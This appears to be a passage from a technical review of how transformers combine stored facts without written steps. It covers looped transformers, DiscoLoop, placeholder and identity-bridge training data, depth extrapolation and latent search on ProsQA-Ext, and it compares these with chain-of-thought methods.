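An ordinary transformer can identify Bob in its middle layers and still fail to look up his wife, because it stores that fact in layers the computation has already passed. Several researchers attribute this failure to the architecture or the training data rather than to hidden reasoning itself. Kohli and colleagues point to each layer having its own weights, while Venuto and Venuto point to training data in which the held-back facts never appear as the second lookup. If either explanation is right, a different architecture or different data should let a model combine separately learned facts without writing anything down.

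### Running the same layers again

To define a looped transformer formally, let h⁽⁰⁾ be the vectors for the tokens in the question, and let f be a stack of L layers. The model computes

h⁽ʳ⁺¹⁾ = f(h⁽ʳ⁾) for r = 0, 1, …, R − 1

with the same weights in f every time, and predicts the answer from the last position of h⁽ᴿ⁾. With R = 1 this is an ordinary transformer. With L = 4 and R = 2, the vectors go through eight layers of computation, but the model has only four layers of weights. Networks that repeat the same weights many times are prone to unstable training. Kohli and colleagues therefore set part of each layer to zero at the start, so that a loop at first returns its input unchanged.

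They trained a four-layer stack with one, two, four or eight loops in a world the same size as Wang and colleagues', with the same 5% of facts held back. The model never learned to combine held-back facts with one loop, but it did after about 7,000 epochs with two loops and about 2,000 with four. Extra loops make each epoch slower, but models with more loops still learned in fewer hours of training.

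An ordinary eight-layer transformer does as much computation as the four-layer stack run twice and has twice as many layers of weights, but its accuracy on held-back facts stayed at zero however long it trained. The looped model's success must therefore come from sharing weights, not from the additional computation.

The looped models learned in three stages. With four loops, the model fitted its training data within about 100 epochs. It then learned to answer new questions about familiar facts, and it began to combine the held-back facts only after it could answer those questions almost perfectly. When Kohli and colleagues looked inside a two-loop model, they could not reliably read the bridge entity in the first stage, which suggests that the model was recalling memorized answers. They could read it in the second stage, and the correct answer followed for familiar facts. If they had stopped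 training at that stage, the looped model would have seemed to share the ordinary transformer's limitation.

Their comparison also complicates the earlier explanation of why ordinary transformers fail. Wang and colleagues could read the bridge at layer 5 even for held-back facts, so only the second lookup was missing. In Kohli and colleagues' eight-layer model, the bridge for held-back facts became readable only at layer 7 or later, which left hardly any layers for a second lookup. Looping would help in both cases, because the second loop can use all the stored facts and starts after the first has had enough layers to find Bob.

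Zhang and colleagues independently obtained similar results by making the upper four layers of an eight-layer transformer share weights with the lower four. They tested the model on symbols and on sentences built from Wikidata, a public database of facts.

| Held back from combinations | Ordinary, symbols | Looped, symbols | Looped, sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fact only | over 80% | 97% | 98% |
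| Second fact only | near zero | 97% | 79% |
| Both facts | near zero | 84% | 66% |

Sharing weights also changed how the model represented Bob. The cosine similarity between the bridge vector at layer 5 and the vector for the same name at layer 1 rose from close to zero in the ordinary transformer to 0.81. The same weights have to process both vectors, so training favours a common form.

Storing each fact in both halves of the network is not enough. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues left the weights separate and fed the token vectors for every fact directly into layer 5, training the upper four layers to produce the answer. Accuracy rose to nearly 100% when only the second fact was held back, but it fell to about 6% when only the first was held back and reached only about 4% when both were. The upper layers now had the facts, but they apparently did not identify Bob when a held-back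 fact had led to him.

### A bridge the next loop cannot use

A harder test shows that looping can leave much the same problem. In *DiscoLoop*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) built two graphs of facts, A and B, each with 500 entities and 5,000 facts. The graphs shared relations such as "wife" but no entities. The model learned each fact in both graphs as a single statement, along with 10,000 two-hop questions from graph A. The researchers then asked it two-hop questions about graph B.

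Kohli and colleagues' held-back facts were less isolated. Each entity in their world had about 20 facts, and on average only one was held back, so the model had almost certainly seen questions in which Bob was the link, even if none asked about his wife. In graph B, no entity had ever been a link. Fu and colleagues also supplied only two questions for each fact in graph A, compared with about seven in Kohli and colleagues' data.

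With two loops, Fu and colleagues' model answered 71.1% of new questions about graph A but only 8.3% of those about graph B. It answered only 8.8% of its training questions after one loop and all of them after two, so it had not simply memorized them. When the researchers converted the vector at "son" into words after the first loop, the correct bridge entity had a probability of 1.000 for both graphs. A single loop was also enough to recall any stored fact. On graph B, then, the model could find Bob and could recall who Bob's wife was, but it usually failed to do one after the other.

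The remaining problem was the form of the vector. Its cosine similarity to Bob's token vector, the input the model receives when it reads the word "Bob", was 0.33 for graph A and 0.27 for graph B. Bob can still have a probability of 1.000, because he only has to score well above every other token, and the rest of the vector can contain anything that doesn't change that. But a similarity of 0.27 means that only about 7% of the vector's squared length lies in Bob's direction, so the second loop gives the layers a very different input from the clean token vector they received when they learned about Bob's wife.

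Fu and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the vector in the finished model, with no further training. They replaced the vector h at the position of "son" with

(1 − α)h + αw

where w is the normalized token vector of whichever entity the model rated most probable. With α = 0.1, accuracy on graph B rose from 8.3% to 25.9%. With α at about 0.5, accuracy on both graphs was close to 100%. This is strong evidence, because the intervention gives the model no new information. It takes the entity the model has already identified and presents it in the form in which the model learned facts about it.

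Writing "Bob" makes the same conversion automatically, because the next pass starts from Bob's token vector. Written steps therefore seem to help models combine stored facts partly because of this conversion, which a model can also make without outputting the word.

### Building the conversion into the loop

DiscoLoop makes the conversion part of the architecture. Between loops, at every position, it calculates an average of all the token vectors, weighted by how probable the model considers each token:

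Φ(h) = p₁w₁ + p₂w₂ + … + pᵥwᵥ

Here V is the size of the vocabulary, the p's are the probabilities the model would assign to each token if it predicted one from h, and the w's are the token vectors. If the model gives Bob a probability of 99%, the average is almost exactly Bob's token vector. DiscoLoop rescales this average and adds it to h, so the next loop gets both the clean vector and the original one. Unlike a single chosen token, the average can represent several candidates at once, and it changes smoothly with the weights, so ordinary training methods can adjust it.

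Fu and colleagues report nearly perfect accuracy on both graphs. Early in training, DiscoLoop memorized the answers to its training questions and could produce them after one loop. Around epoch 500 it could no longer do this in one loop, and its accuracy on new questions jumped above 80%. The plain loop went through the same change later and less completely. When the facts were English sentences such as "Finley's teacher is Anya", DiscoLoop reached about 95% accuracy on graph B, while the plain loop failed. When trained on two-hop and three-hop questions, DiscoLoop correctly answered roughly 65% of three-hop questions about graph B, while the plain loop stayed near zero.

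In ordinary language modelling, the gain was small. Fu and colleagues trained models with 440 million parameters on 20 billion tokens of educational and mathematical text. DiscoLoop averaged 50.5% on seven standard benchmarks, compared with 49.3% for a plain loop and 49.8% for PonderLM, an earlier design that passes on only the averaged token vector. These benchmarks don't test whether a model can combine separately learned facts, and a difference of one point between single training runs could easily be due to chance.

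### Conditions under which the repair fails

Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, could not reproduce DiscoLoop's main result. They built the same two graphs and ran the published design 32 times with various settings, but it never learned to combine facts from graph B. It failed because DiscoLoop also feeds back a converted vector at the position where the model gives its answer. If the model has memorized an answer by the end of the first loop, the second loop can just copy it, so the model never has to learn a second lookup. When Zhang and Chen removed the feedback at that position, two runs reached 97% and 100% on graph B. The DiscoLoop paper does not specify every training setting, and Zhang and Chen do not know which one allowed the original runs to avoid copying.

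Their own design, Baton, puts the converted bridge in a separate slot, which only later positions can read. When they trained it to predict only the answers, two of its three versions were almost perfect on graph B. They predicted that the model would fail if the slot instead held the raw hidden vector, scaled to the usual length of a token vector but not converted. With this change, accuracy on graph B dropped to 3% or less, while accuracy on graph A stayed above 90%. The first loop still identified the right bridge for at least 99.9% of the graph B questions. This result supports Fu and colleagues' explanation more directly than their comparison of architectures does, because only the form of the bridge changed.

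In Zhang and Chen's experiments, a plain loop failed completely on graph B with either two or four two-hop sentences per fact. They think the loop needs more of these sentences, since Kohli and colleagues' model succeeded with about seven per fact. Fu and colleagues instead stress that the two graphs share no entities. The failed and successful experiments differ in both respects, so they do not show which matters more.

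Kohli and colleagues trained their models to predict only the answer, as did Fu and colleagues in their experiments with symbols. Language models normally learn to predict every token, which causes a further difficulty. In "Alice's son's wife is Carol", the token after "Alice's son's" is "wife", so the position that should identify Bob as Alice's son is instead trained to predict a relation. One version of Baton uses that position to find the bridge, and under ordinary training it never answered questions about graph B correctly. When Zhang and Chen stopped training that position to predict the relation, accuracy peaked at 93% on average but later fell to 6%.

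Another version works out the bridge in a separate set of vectors that don't have to predict anything. Under ordinary training, its accuracy on graph B rose to 78% on average and then fell to 49%. When trained on answers alone, it ended at 99%. During the decline, the model could still recall every fact in graph B and usually found the right bridge, so it was losing the ability to do the second lookup. Zhang and Chen could not explain why, but they ruled out the randomness of the training examples as the only cause, because the decline continued when they replaced uncertain targets with exact probabilities. If larger models behave this way, a model could acquire this ability during training and lose it before anyone tests for it.

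### Showing single facts in a second position

Venuto and Venuto kept the architecture and changed how single facts appear in the training data. Normally the model sees "Bob, wife, Carol", with Bob first and "wife" second. In the question "Alice, son, wife", it has to work out at the second position that Alice's son is Bob, then apply "wife" at the third. They added a copy of every fact with a meaningless token in front, as in "placeholder, Bob, wife, Carol", so that Bob and "wife" occupy the same positions as in the second lookup. The new examples contain only single facts, and the held-back facts still never appear in a two-hop question.

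With this addition, an ordinary eight-layer transformer learned to combine held-back facts and eventually reached full accuracy. Without it, the model's accuracy stayed near zero. To find out which parts of the data mattered, the researchers removed them one at a time:

| Familiar facts with placeholder | Held-back facts with placeholder | Two-hop questions in training | Combines held-back facts? |
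|---|---|---|---|
| All | All | Yes | Yes |
| None | All | Yes | No |
| All | Some | Yes | Partly |
| All | All | No | No |

The second row is the most surprising, because the model had seen every held-back fact in the right position and still could not use it. Venuto and Venuto suggest that because the model sees familiar facts both in two-hop questions and after a placeholder, it can learn to treat the two alike, and then do the same with held-back facts that it has seen only after a placeholder. The last row shows that the placeholder format alone does not teach the model to combine facts, since without two-hop questions the model failed on familiar facts as well.

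This explanation is plausible but incomplete. "Bob" still enters at the first layer in the new examples, so the model could look up his wife in its lower layers, as it did before, and matching the position does not force it to store the fact at the right depth. Zhang and colleagues controlled the depth by training the upper layers directly, but Venuto and Venuto report only accuracy and do not show where the repaired model stores its facts.

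The successful runs also used a small world of 200 entities and 20 relations, in which every entity had every relation, and about 12.6 two-hop questions per fact. In a world of the original size, giving every held-back fact a placeholder raised accuracy on those facts, but not to 100% in the training time available. Giving only some of them a placeholder did not help at all. The researchers expect longer training would bring accuracy to 100% when every held-back fact has a placeholder, but they could not test this.

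### Teaching the model that Bob is Bob

Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) made a smaller change in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*. They observed that the usual training data doesn't require a model to treat Bob as an answer and Bob as an input as the same person. They added examples in which the input and the correct output are both "Bob", and called this an identity bridge. They trained their models on single facts and these examples, with no two-hop questions.

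In the simplest setting, with one first relation and one second relation, several common transformer designs answered nearly all two-hop questions. Accuracy fell steadily as the number of first relations increased from one to nine. When the researchers kept only a fraction of the identity examples, accuracy closely followed that fraction.

Lin and colleagues attribute the effect to a shortcut. They analysed a one-layer model that gives each token a list of scores for all possible outputs and adds up the lists for the tokens in the question. In the simplest setting, it works like this:

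- "Bob" has to score highly for Carol, because of the fact about his wife, and also for Bob, because of the identity example.
- "Alice" has to score highly for Bob, because of the fact about her son.
- Training favours solutions in which different tokens share the same patterns of scores. Since "Alice" and "Bob" both favour Bob, "Alice" comes to favour Carol too.
- "Wife" raises the scores of everyone who could be an answer to a second lookup and lowers the scores of everyone who could be a bridge.

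Adding the scores for "Alice", "son" and "wife" then gives Carol, though the model never identifies Alice's son. Lin and colleagues prove that, in a large enough version of this setting, the correct answer always gets the highest score with the identity examples and never does without them. The shortcut works because Alice leads to only one possible answer. If she also has a mother and an employer, each with a different spouse, "Alice" will raise the scores of all three spouses, and adding scores is a poor way to choose among them. Full GPT-2 models lost accuracy at about the same rate as the one-layer model, which suggests they relied on a similar shortcut.

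Stronger weight decay or smaller initial weights recovered much of the lost accuracy. They also brought the hidden vector for "Alice, son" closer to the one for "Bob", so these models may have begun to combine the facts properly. But Venuto and Venuto also tried identity examples without two-hop questions in their own world, where any of 20 relations could come first or second. Accuracy there was zero, even on familiar facts.

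### Learning new facts later

All these models learned their facts and the skill of combining them in the same training run. A system in use would also have to combine facts it learns later. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* tests whether transformers that share weights between layers can do this. After the main training, the researchers taught them 2,000 new facts, along with 8,000 old ones and the two-hop questions answerable from the old facts.

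Suppose the new fact is that Bob's landlord is Eve. The models could immediately answer questions that used it in the first lookup, such as "the employer of Bob's landlord". They could not answer "the landlord of Alice's son", although they correctly identified the son as Bob. To use the new fact in the second lookup, they needed either another long period of training or many more examples.

This result is disappointing for looping, because if shared weights alone made every fact available at every step, the model should have been able to use Eve as soon as it learned about her. The pattern fits Fu and colleagues' finding that a hidden vector for Bob can be readable without working as an input, but the study did not test that explanation.

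It also examines whether the long training needed for grokking produces a better model. In one comparison, the researchers added training questions that paired each held-back fact with a familiar one, in both the first and the second position. The model then learned to combine two held-back facts within 300,000 steps, instead of about a million. It found the bridge in the same way and was no better or worse at using new facts. When the added questions used the held-back facts only in the second position, the model also became accurate, but the bridge did not appear in its middle layers. That model later memorized new facts but could not combine them with old ones. A model can therefore be accurate on held-back facts while using a method that doesn't extend to facts it learns later.

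### What each repair requires in advance

The repairs differ in how much the designer has to know about future questions. Adding training questions that use every held-back fact in both positions requires the most knowledge, and it comes close to abandoning the test because those facts are no longer held back. This may be reasonable for a small database, but for a language model trained on ordinary text, nobody could list all the facts, let alone write questions for them.

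With the placeholder method, the designer does not need to know which facts will be combined, so far fewer examples are needed. A world with 40,000 facts and 20 facts per entity has about 800,000 possible two-hop questions, but the method adds only 40,000 examples. The designer does have to know where in the question the second lookup will happen. This is easy when every question is exactly three tokens long, but in English, "the wife of Alice's son" and "the woman Alice's son married" put the same lookup in different places. A three-hop question would presumably require another copy of each fact for the third position. The designer also has to include every fact, because the method does little or nothing for those left out.

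Identity examples are easy to produce because they require only a list of entities that might serve as links, and that list could include every entity. So far, however, they have worked without two-hop training only where each starting point leads to few possible answers.

Looping requires no information about individual facts, but the training data must still contain many two-hop questions about some facts. The model also needs enough loops for the number of lookups, especially with longer chains. Converting the bridge into a token vector between loops seems to reduce the number of questions needed, but this requires the vocabulary to have a token for the bridge, as it did for every entity in the symbolic experiments. No single token vector represents a long name or a half-finished plan, whereas a model that writes its steps can use as many tokens as it needs.

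## Chains longer than those in training

A model that can combine two facts may still fail when a question needs ten. Depth extrapolation is the ability to answer such questions after training only on questions that need fewer facts. Longer chains can instead be added to the training data, but for hidden reasoning this soon takes a lot of resources.

### What each extra hop costs

In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) measured how much training data such reasoning needs. They trained GPT-2 Small from scratch in an invented world of 500 people and 20 relations. The model read every fact as an ordinary sentence and had to answer questions such as "Who is the instructor of the teacher of Jennifer?" with a name and no written steps. The people were arranged in five levels, and each relation led to someone one level up. Every question started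 from one of the 100 people at the bottom, so there are 100 × 20ᵏ possible questions with k hops. The table shows the smallest training set they tried that gave more than 80% accuracy on new questions of the same length.

| Hops | Possible questions | Training questions needed | Accuracy with half as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | – |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 5% |
| 4 | 16 million | 2 million | 6% |

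Each extra hop multiplied the required data by ten, and pretrained GPT-2 needed just as much data. Longer training might lower the exact figures, since these runs lasted only 20,000 to 40,000 steps and grokking can take far more.

The amount of training data needed depends on the number of possible combinations rather than the number of lookups. When each of the first two hops allowed only one relation, the model still had to make four lookups, but there were only 40,000 possible questions, and it learned the task from 20,000 examples, as it had with two hops. Training on shorter chains first also helped. A model that learned two-hop, then three-hop, then four-hop questions needed only 100,000 four-hop questions, plus 132,000 shorter ones. Mixing the same questions together from the start helped much less.

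Longer chains also need more layers. In a smaller world, the model needed three layers to exceed 90% accuracy on two-hop questions, four layers for three hops and five for four. Yao, Du and colleagues found the reason by swapping hidden vectors between questions. In the 12-layer model, the first intermediate person affected the answer mainly through layer 1, the second through layers 2 and 3, and so on upwards. They also prove that, for some sets of relations, a transformer that answers k-hop questions must have at least

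L ≥ k / (8pdH)

layers, where p is the number of bits of precision, d the width of the vectors and H the number of attention heads. The proof assumes that attention doesn't depend on the person the question starts from. It counts how much information about the relations can reach the final positions, and shows that this is too little to distinguish all the possible chains unless L grows with k. But the bound is very loose. For GPT-2 Small at 16-bit precision, the denominator is about 1.2 million, so the formula doesn't require a second layer until the chain has more than a million hops. The experiments are much better evidence that depth limits models of this kind.

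All these test questions had the same number of hops as questions in training. As chains grew longer, an ordinary transformer would eventually have too few layers to complete them, whether or not it had been trained to internalize its reasoning.

### Adding loops after training

A looped transformer can get more depth without more training, because its user can run the same layers more times. Kohli and colleagues tested whether this lets it follow longer chains through facts stored in its weights. Using 200 entities and 10 relations, they trained a four-layer stack on a curriculum that started with single facts and two-hop questions. Once the model answered 95% of new two-hop questions correctly, they added three-hop questions, and so on until it failed to reach 95%.

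In an early experiment, models trained on up to 40 hops seemed to succeed at 80. But when the researchers swapped hidden vectors in a 60-hop question, only the last few relations had much effect on the answer, because the model had found a shortcut. If many people share an employer, for example, each lookup leaves fewer possible answers, and after enough lookups the end of the question nearly determines the answer, whoever it started from. The researchers had to redesign the invented world so that no two entities led to the same entity through the same relation. All 200 answers then remained possible however many relations the model read, so it had to follow the whole chain.

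In this world, a stack that ran six times in training learned chains of up to 13 hops, and one that ran eight times learned 16. Most of the training went into the first few hops. One model took over 1.3 million training steps to learn four-hop questions, but comparatively few more to reach 19 hops. It seems to have found a general rule for taking the next hop, which it could extend to longer chains with little more training.

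Yet the models could handle chains longer than those in training only if they had trained with more than four loops and used extra loops at inference. With those extra loops, the model trained with eight went from 16 hops to 24. To compare training methods fairly, the researchers also trained models on the same questions, with at most 12 hops. With extra loops at inference, the six-loop model reached 14 hops and the eight-loop model reached 19. A model trained with a random number of loops, from two to eight, also reached 19. Ordinary transformers with 8, 16 or 24 layers did not extrapolate.

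This is good evidence that hidden reasoning can go deeper than it did in training. However, Kohli and colleagues didn't test a model that wrote out its steps, so the experiment doesn't show which method would go further. Success also depended on how the weights were initialized. With the usual random initialization instead of the one they chose, five runs of the same model gave quite different results, and some did not benefit from extra loops.

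### When extra loops do harm

Adding loops eventually makes the answers worse, an effect known as overthinking. Kohli and colleagues tracked it by comparing the model's score for the correct entity with its score for the strongest competitor. The gap widened with each loop up to a peak, then shrank. The peak was lower for longer chains. Overthinking therefore limits how long a chain a model can handle by adding loops, because the longest chains need the most loops and their smaller gap is the easiest to erase.

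The likely reason is that a model trained with a fixed number of loops never has to keep an answer once it has found it. The lead shrank much more slowly when training varied the number of loops. Feeding the question back in at every loop, which had helped in earlier work on other tasks, did not solve the problem here.

A model in use also needs to know when to stop, since nobody can tell it how many hops a question will take. An earlier rule stops when the model's predictions barely change from one loop to the next. If pₜ is the set of probabilities the model gives to possible answers after loop t, the rule measures the change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. Kohli and colleagues found that this often stopped the model too early, when its predictions had stopped moving but it was still unsure. They added a second condition based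 on entropy, H, which is high when the probability is spread over many answers. Their rule stops only when

KL(pₜ ‖ pₜ₋₁) < 0.01 and H(pₜ) < 3.00

The combined rule gave better accuracy and used more loops for longer chains.

Chen (2026), in *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer*, used a looped model whose design makes overthinking less likely. A gate controls how much of each vector is replaced after every loop, and at the start of training it keeps about 88% of the old vector. During training, the model ran for five to eight loops on graphs that needed one to five hops. An attention mask let information move along only one arrow per loop, so an eight-hop question needed at least eight loops. With enough loops, the model solved every eight-hop question, and running it for up to 20 loops did little harm. On 10-hop questions, its accuracy fell to chance. A model with vectors twice as wide reached 84%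 on those questions, so width also limits how many hops the model can handle.

But looping is not always necessary. In Chen's second task, models evaluated nested expressions of true and false values, such as "not (true and false)". After training on up to eight levels of nesting, the looped model averaged 95% on deeper expressions, and an ordinary transformer with about six times as many parameters averaged 97%. A third task used shuffled sentences about family relations. The looped model, trained on chains of two to five links, was still above chance at seven links but close to guessing by nine. How far a model extrapolates evidently depends on the task as well as the architecture.

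### A task where written steps did worst

The strongest evidence against written steps comes from *Not All Thinking Is Created Equal* (Cheng and Zhang, 2026). The paper extends ProsQA, the task of deciding which of two categories a named individual belongs to, into ProsQA-Ext, which tests models on longer chains than those in training. The training set contained 400,000 problems whose shortest route had three to six hops, and the harder test set had routes of seven to twelve. As in ProsQA, the question supplied all the facts.

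They trained five versions of one small transformer from scratch, with four layers and vectors of 256 numbers:

- The direct model answered immediately.
- The written-step model first wrote the shortest route from the individual to the right category.
- The pause-token model had six contentless tokens before its answer.
- The full-latent model had six continuous thoughts, and could still look back at the question while answering.
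- The bottleneck-latent model also had six continuous thoughts, but could see nothing else when it produced its answer.

On new problems with three to six hops, both latent models were almost perfect and the pause-token model was close behind. The written-step model was also accurate overall, though less so on longer routes, and the direct model, which answers immediately, did worst. On routes of seven to twelve hops, the latent models stayed clearly ahead, with the bottleneck version slightly better than the other. The written-step model came last, behind even the direct model.

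To find out why, Cheng and Zhang looked for shortcuts. In the training graphs, the right category tended to have fewer incoming arrows than the wrong one, and the right first step tended to have fewer incoming and more outgoing arrows than its alternatives. A model could therefore do well without following the whole route. The researchers made pairs of problems with the same correct answer but with one of these cues reversed between them. When they moved arrows so that the right category had more incoming ones, the direct and pause-token models became much less accurate. The latent models' accuracy changed far less, and the written-step model's hardly changed. Reversing the first-step cue made only the written-step model much less accurate. It tended to choose the first step with the lower number of incoming minus outgoing arrows, and choosing the wrong step often led to a wrong answer.

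A model can write out a proof and still use a shortcut to choose its steps. The proof shows the steps but not why the model chose them.

### What the latent models learned

Cheng and Zhang then tested whether the latent models searched outwards from the individual, following one set of arrows after another. They first compared each model's hidden vectors with the categories that such a search would reach at each stage. In the latent models, later thoughts matched later stages of the search, most consistently in the bottleneck version. The direct and pause-token models showed almost no such progression, and no model clearly matched a backward search from the two candidates.

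This match could be a by-product, so they also changed the thoughts directly. They swapped the destinations of two arrows a certain number of hops from the start of a problem, which made the other category the correct answer. They ran the model on both versions, moved one thought from the changed version into the original, and let the model compute the remaining thoughts and answer. If the model searches step by step, a swap near the start should already affect an early thought, while a swap far along the route should affect only later ones. The bottleneck model showed this pattern, which was weaker in the full-latent model and absent in the pause-token model.

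Six thoughts were enough for the bottleneck model to handle twelve hops, so it must have covered more than one hop per thought on the longest routes. It did equally well with five, six or seven thoughts, while the full-latent model got worse with five. The researchers call the procedure a "soft" loop because its steps do not line up exactly with hops. The number of hops it can handle must still be limited, since six passes through four layers provide only a fixed amount of sequential computation.

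In the last experiment, the researchers looked for the parts of the network that do the search. The bottleneck model has 16 attention heads and four feed-forward blocks, which process each position's vector separately. The researchers replaced these 20 components one at a time with their average output while the model computed its thoughts, and they continued as long as its answers stayed mostly the same, which left eight components. On other problems with seven to twelve hops, this reduced model chose the same answer as the full model 90.9% of the time. Keeping eight random components instead gave 55.8% agreement, and removing the chosen eight gave 52.7%, both close to the 50% expected by chance. Moving thoughts between problems changed the reduced model's answers almost as often as the full model's.

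One attention head in the top layer performs much of the search. For a statement such as "every wug is a zorp", it uses "wug" to determine whether the statement is relevant and then retrieves "zorp". The feed-forward block in the same layer helps add the result to the next thought, and other heads compare the thought with the two candidates. This is direct evidence of a reusable search step, which ProsQA accuracy alone could not provide.

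These latent models also learned without a curriculum. They never saw a written route, and their training mixed all the lengths from the start. Coconut without its curriculum did no better than answer-only training on the original ProsQA, and Gu and Fu's theory predicts that training will stall when the thoughts are supervised only through the final answer. Cheng and Zhang considerably extended the training set and started from random weights, whereas Hao and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2. Either difference might explain Cheng and Zhang's success. Their result shows that a model can sometimes learn latent search without being taught the steps.

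### Whether lookahead explains the failure

In Atom-Task, by contrast, models trained on three written steps solved 79% of nine-step problems. One hypothesis that would reconcile the two results is that written steps extrapolate when each step follows from the text so far, but not when the first step requires lookahead. Atom-Task specifies which operation comes next. In ProsQA-Ext, as in ProsQA, the model has to look ahead along the route to choose the right first step. The training proofs leave out that search, so the model would have to do it in its four layers before writing the first word, and would be less likely to succeed on longer routes.

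Cheng and Zhang's longer problems are a less decisive test of this hypothesis than they seem, because of how the graphs are built. Each graph contains two separate routes of equal length, one to each candidate, with side branches that lead nowhere useful. Cheng and Zhang added all the extra arrows to the side branches, so every category on a route has exactly one incoming arrow. Both candidates therefore have the same number of incoming arrows, and the shortcut that the direct and pause-token models relied on gives no information, which explains why they failed. But the written-step model's shortcut should still have worked, because the right first step usually has fewer incoming arrows than the wrong one, so something else probably contributed to that model's failure.

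The length of the proof itself is one possibility, since the model had never written more than six steps and now had to write up to twelve. Yao, Ren and colleagues' model, trained to write two-hop chains, could not write a third hop even though it knew every fact it needed. The same could happen here even if the model always chose the right first step. The model may also have taken wrong turns later in the proof, since the training proofs never showed how to back out of one.

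The single incoming arrow also means that a proof written backwards from a candidate would never branch, as in the small ProsQA graph about Tom. A model trained to write backwards proofs, or to write out its whole search including the dead ends, would be a fairer comparison for the latent models. The experiment shows only that one kind of written proof extrapolates badly in very small models that choose between two answers.

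### Local steps that still fail

Written steps can extrapolate poorly even when each one is local, so the need for lookahead is not the whole explanation. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* reports an example in which Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small pretrained model, learned two tasks that required tracking changes. In the parity task, people turn over a coin one after another and the model has to say which side is up. In the variable task, it has to track several numbers that affect one another. Every change depends only on the current state and the next operation, so neither task needs lookahead.

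The paper compares ordinary written steps with a hybrid method, Thinking States, which reads the question a few tokens at a time and writes a short thought in words, such as "tails", after each piece. It then compresses the thought into vectors and adds them to the next piece of the question. The words never become part of the text the model reads back. All the models reached 100% on the lengths they had trained on and were then tested on sequences of up to 100 operations.

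| Longest training sequence | Parity, written steps | Parity, Thinking States | Variables, written steps | Variables, Thinking States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 operations | 12% | 98% | 7% | 34% |
| 20 operations | 38% | 99% | 35% | 87% |
| 40 operations | 64% | 100% | 88% | 98% |

Guessing would score about 50% on parity, so a score of 12% suggests that the written chains often broke down before they gave a valid answer. The format of the steps may be the cause. In the paper's example, the chain is "heads → tails → heads", which doesn't show which operation the model has reached, so after 60 steps the model has to work out its place in the question from the length of the chain. Thinking States avoids this problem by producing each thought at the point in the question where the coin changes.

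Atom-Task models likewise did worse on longer problems when their steps no longer listed the remaining operations. A step that is simple in principle can therefore still be hard if the model can't track how much of the problem it has completed. But the results for variables also improved greatly with longer training sequences, even though the form of the steps didn't change. Written steps may simply need a wider range of lengths in training than a recurrent method does.

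Thinking States combines written and hidden steps. It learns from written intermediate results and produces words, but carries them forward as vectors. Its success is evidence for updating a state while reading the question, but not much evidence about whether that state has to be wordless.

### Hidden steps that learn from correct intermediate results

*Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning* (Altabaa, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes a more direct comparison on a task that also needs no lookahead. Each problem gives the values of some variables and defines others by equations, such as x₁₀₁ = x₂₃ × x₉₁, with all results taken as remainders after division by 23. A problem counts as solved only if the model gets every value right. Training problems had up to 32 variables and test problems up to 128.

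The written-step model worked through the variables in an order that gave it each value before it was needed. At each step it copied the equation, filled in the values and wrote the result, as in x₁₀₁ = x₂₃ × x₉₁ = 22 × 8 = 15. Its accuracy was almost perfect up to 32 variables and still fairly good at about 40, then fell quickly. Models trained only on final values, with or without loops, solved only small problems.

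Accuracy would fall on longer problems even at a constant error rate, because every value has to be right, but it fell more steeply than that. A model that got 99.9% of values right would solve 97% of problems with 32 variables and 88% of those with 128. Individual steps must therefore have become less reliable in longer problems. The equations clearly marked the model's place, so losing its place is a less likely cause. But the model had to look up earlier values in a much longer text than any it had trained on, and Altabaa and colleagues found that the method of encoding positions greatly affected their results.

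Their alternative was a looped transformer that learned the intermediate values in its hidden vectors. Each loop calculates all the variables whose inputs are ready, so the number of loops depends on the longest chain of equations and not on the total number of variables. The researchers increased the number of loops in proportion to that chain. They then added two further measures in turn:

- Supervised vectors alone went further than written steps, but accuracy gradually fell as the graphs grew.
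- Converting each vector into discrete symbols after every loop, and turning those back into standard vectors for the next one, did considerably better.
- With deliberate errors in some of the values during training, the model also learned to correct its own mistakes. It was then nearly perfect even with 128 variables.

Hidden computation clearly outperformed written steps in this experiment, but the best hidden version still has a lot in common with written steps. Like Wei's multiplication network, it learns from correct intermediate results and rounds each one before using it again. Instead of producing a growing text, the model stores and updates each variable's value in a fixed place, so it doesn't have to search through its own earlier writing.

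Chen seems to contradict this, reporting that supervision at every loop made extrapolation worse. The looped model with wider vectors solved 84% of 10-hop problems when training corrected only its final answer, and about 50% when training also corrected it after every loop. However, the two kinds of supervision ask for different things. Chen asked for the final answer after every loop, including the first, when information could have travelled only one hop. The model could lower its loss at that stage only by guessing from features such as the number of arrows. It did so with 65% accuracy on 12-hop problems, and apparently never learned to follow the longer routes. Altabaa and colleagues corrected only values the model could already have worked out:

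loss = the sum, over every loop t and every variable i with depth(i) ≤ t, of the error in the value of i

where depth(i) is the number of loops needed to reach variable i. This rewards the model for doing the next step and never for guessing an answer ahead of time.

Neither experiment used facts stored in the model's weights. Kohli and colleagues did, but they had no model that wrote out its steps for comparison. So it remains untested which can follow a chain of remembered facts further beyond the lengths it was trained on, a looped model or one that writes out its steps.

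## Maths problems from other datasets

Most of the models tested on longer chains were small networks trained from scratch on artificial tasks. Pretrained models that solve word problems are closer to the systems people use, and researchers usually test them under dataset shift. They train the models on GSM8K-Aug, about 385,000 problems made by expanding the GSM8K training set with GPT-4, in which the steps are bare equations such as "600 × 30 / 100 = 180". They then test on GSM8K and three other school arithmetic datasets: GSM-Hard, MultiArith and SVAMP.

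Even on familiar problems from GSM8K, Coconut scored 34%, compared with 43% for written steps. Later methods have narrowed the gap by tying the hidden vectors more closely to the written steps during training.

### From one matched position to every step

*CODI* (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) trained one model in two roles. As the teacher, it reads the written steps before it answers, while as the student it produces six continuous thoughts instead. In both roles, the answer follows the words "The answer is:", and an extra loss pulls the student's hidden vectors at that colon towards the teacher's in every layer. The teacher has read all the steps by that point, so its vectors should contain what it needs for the answer.

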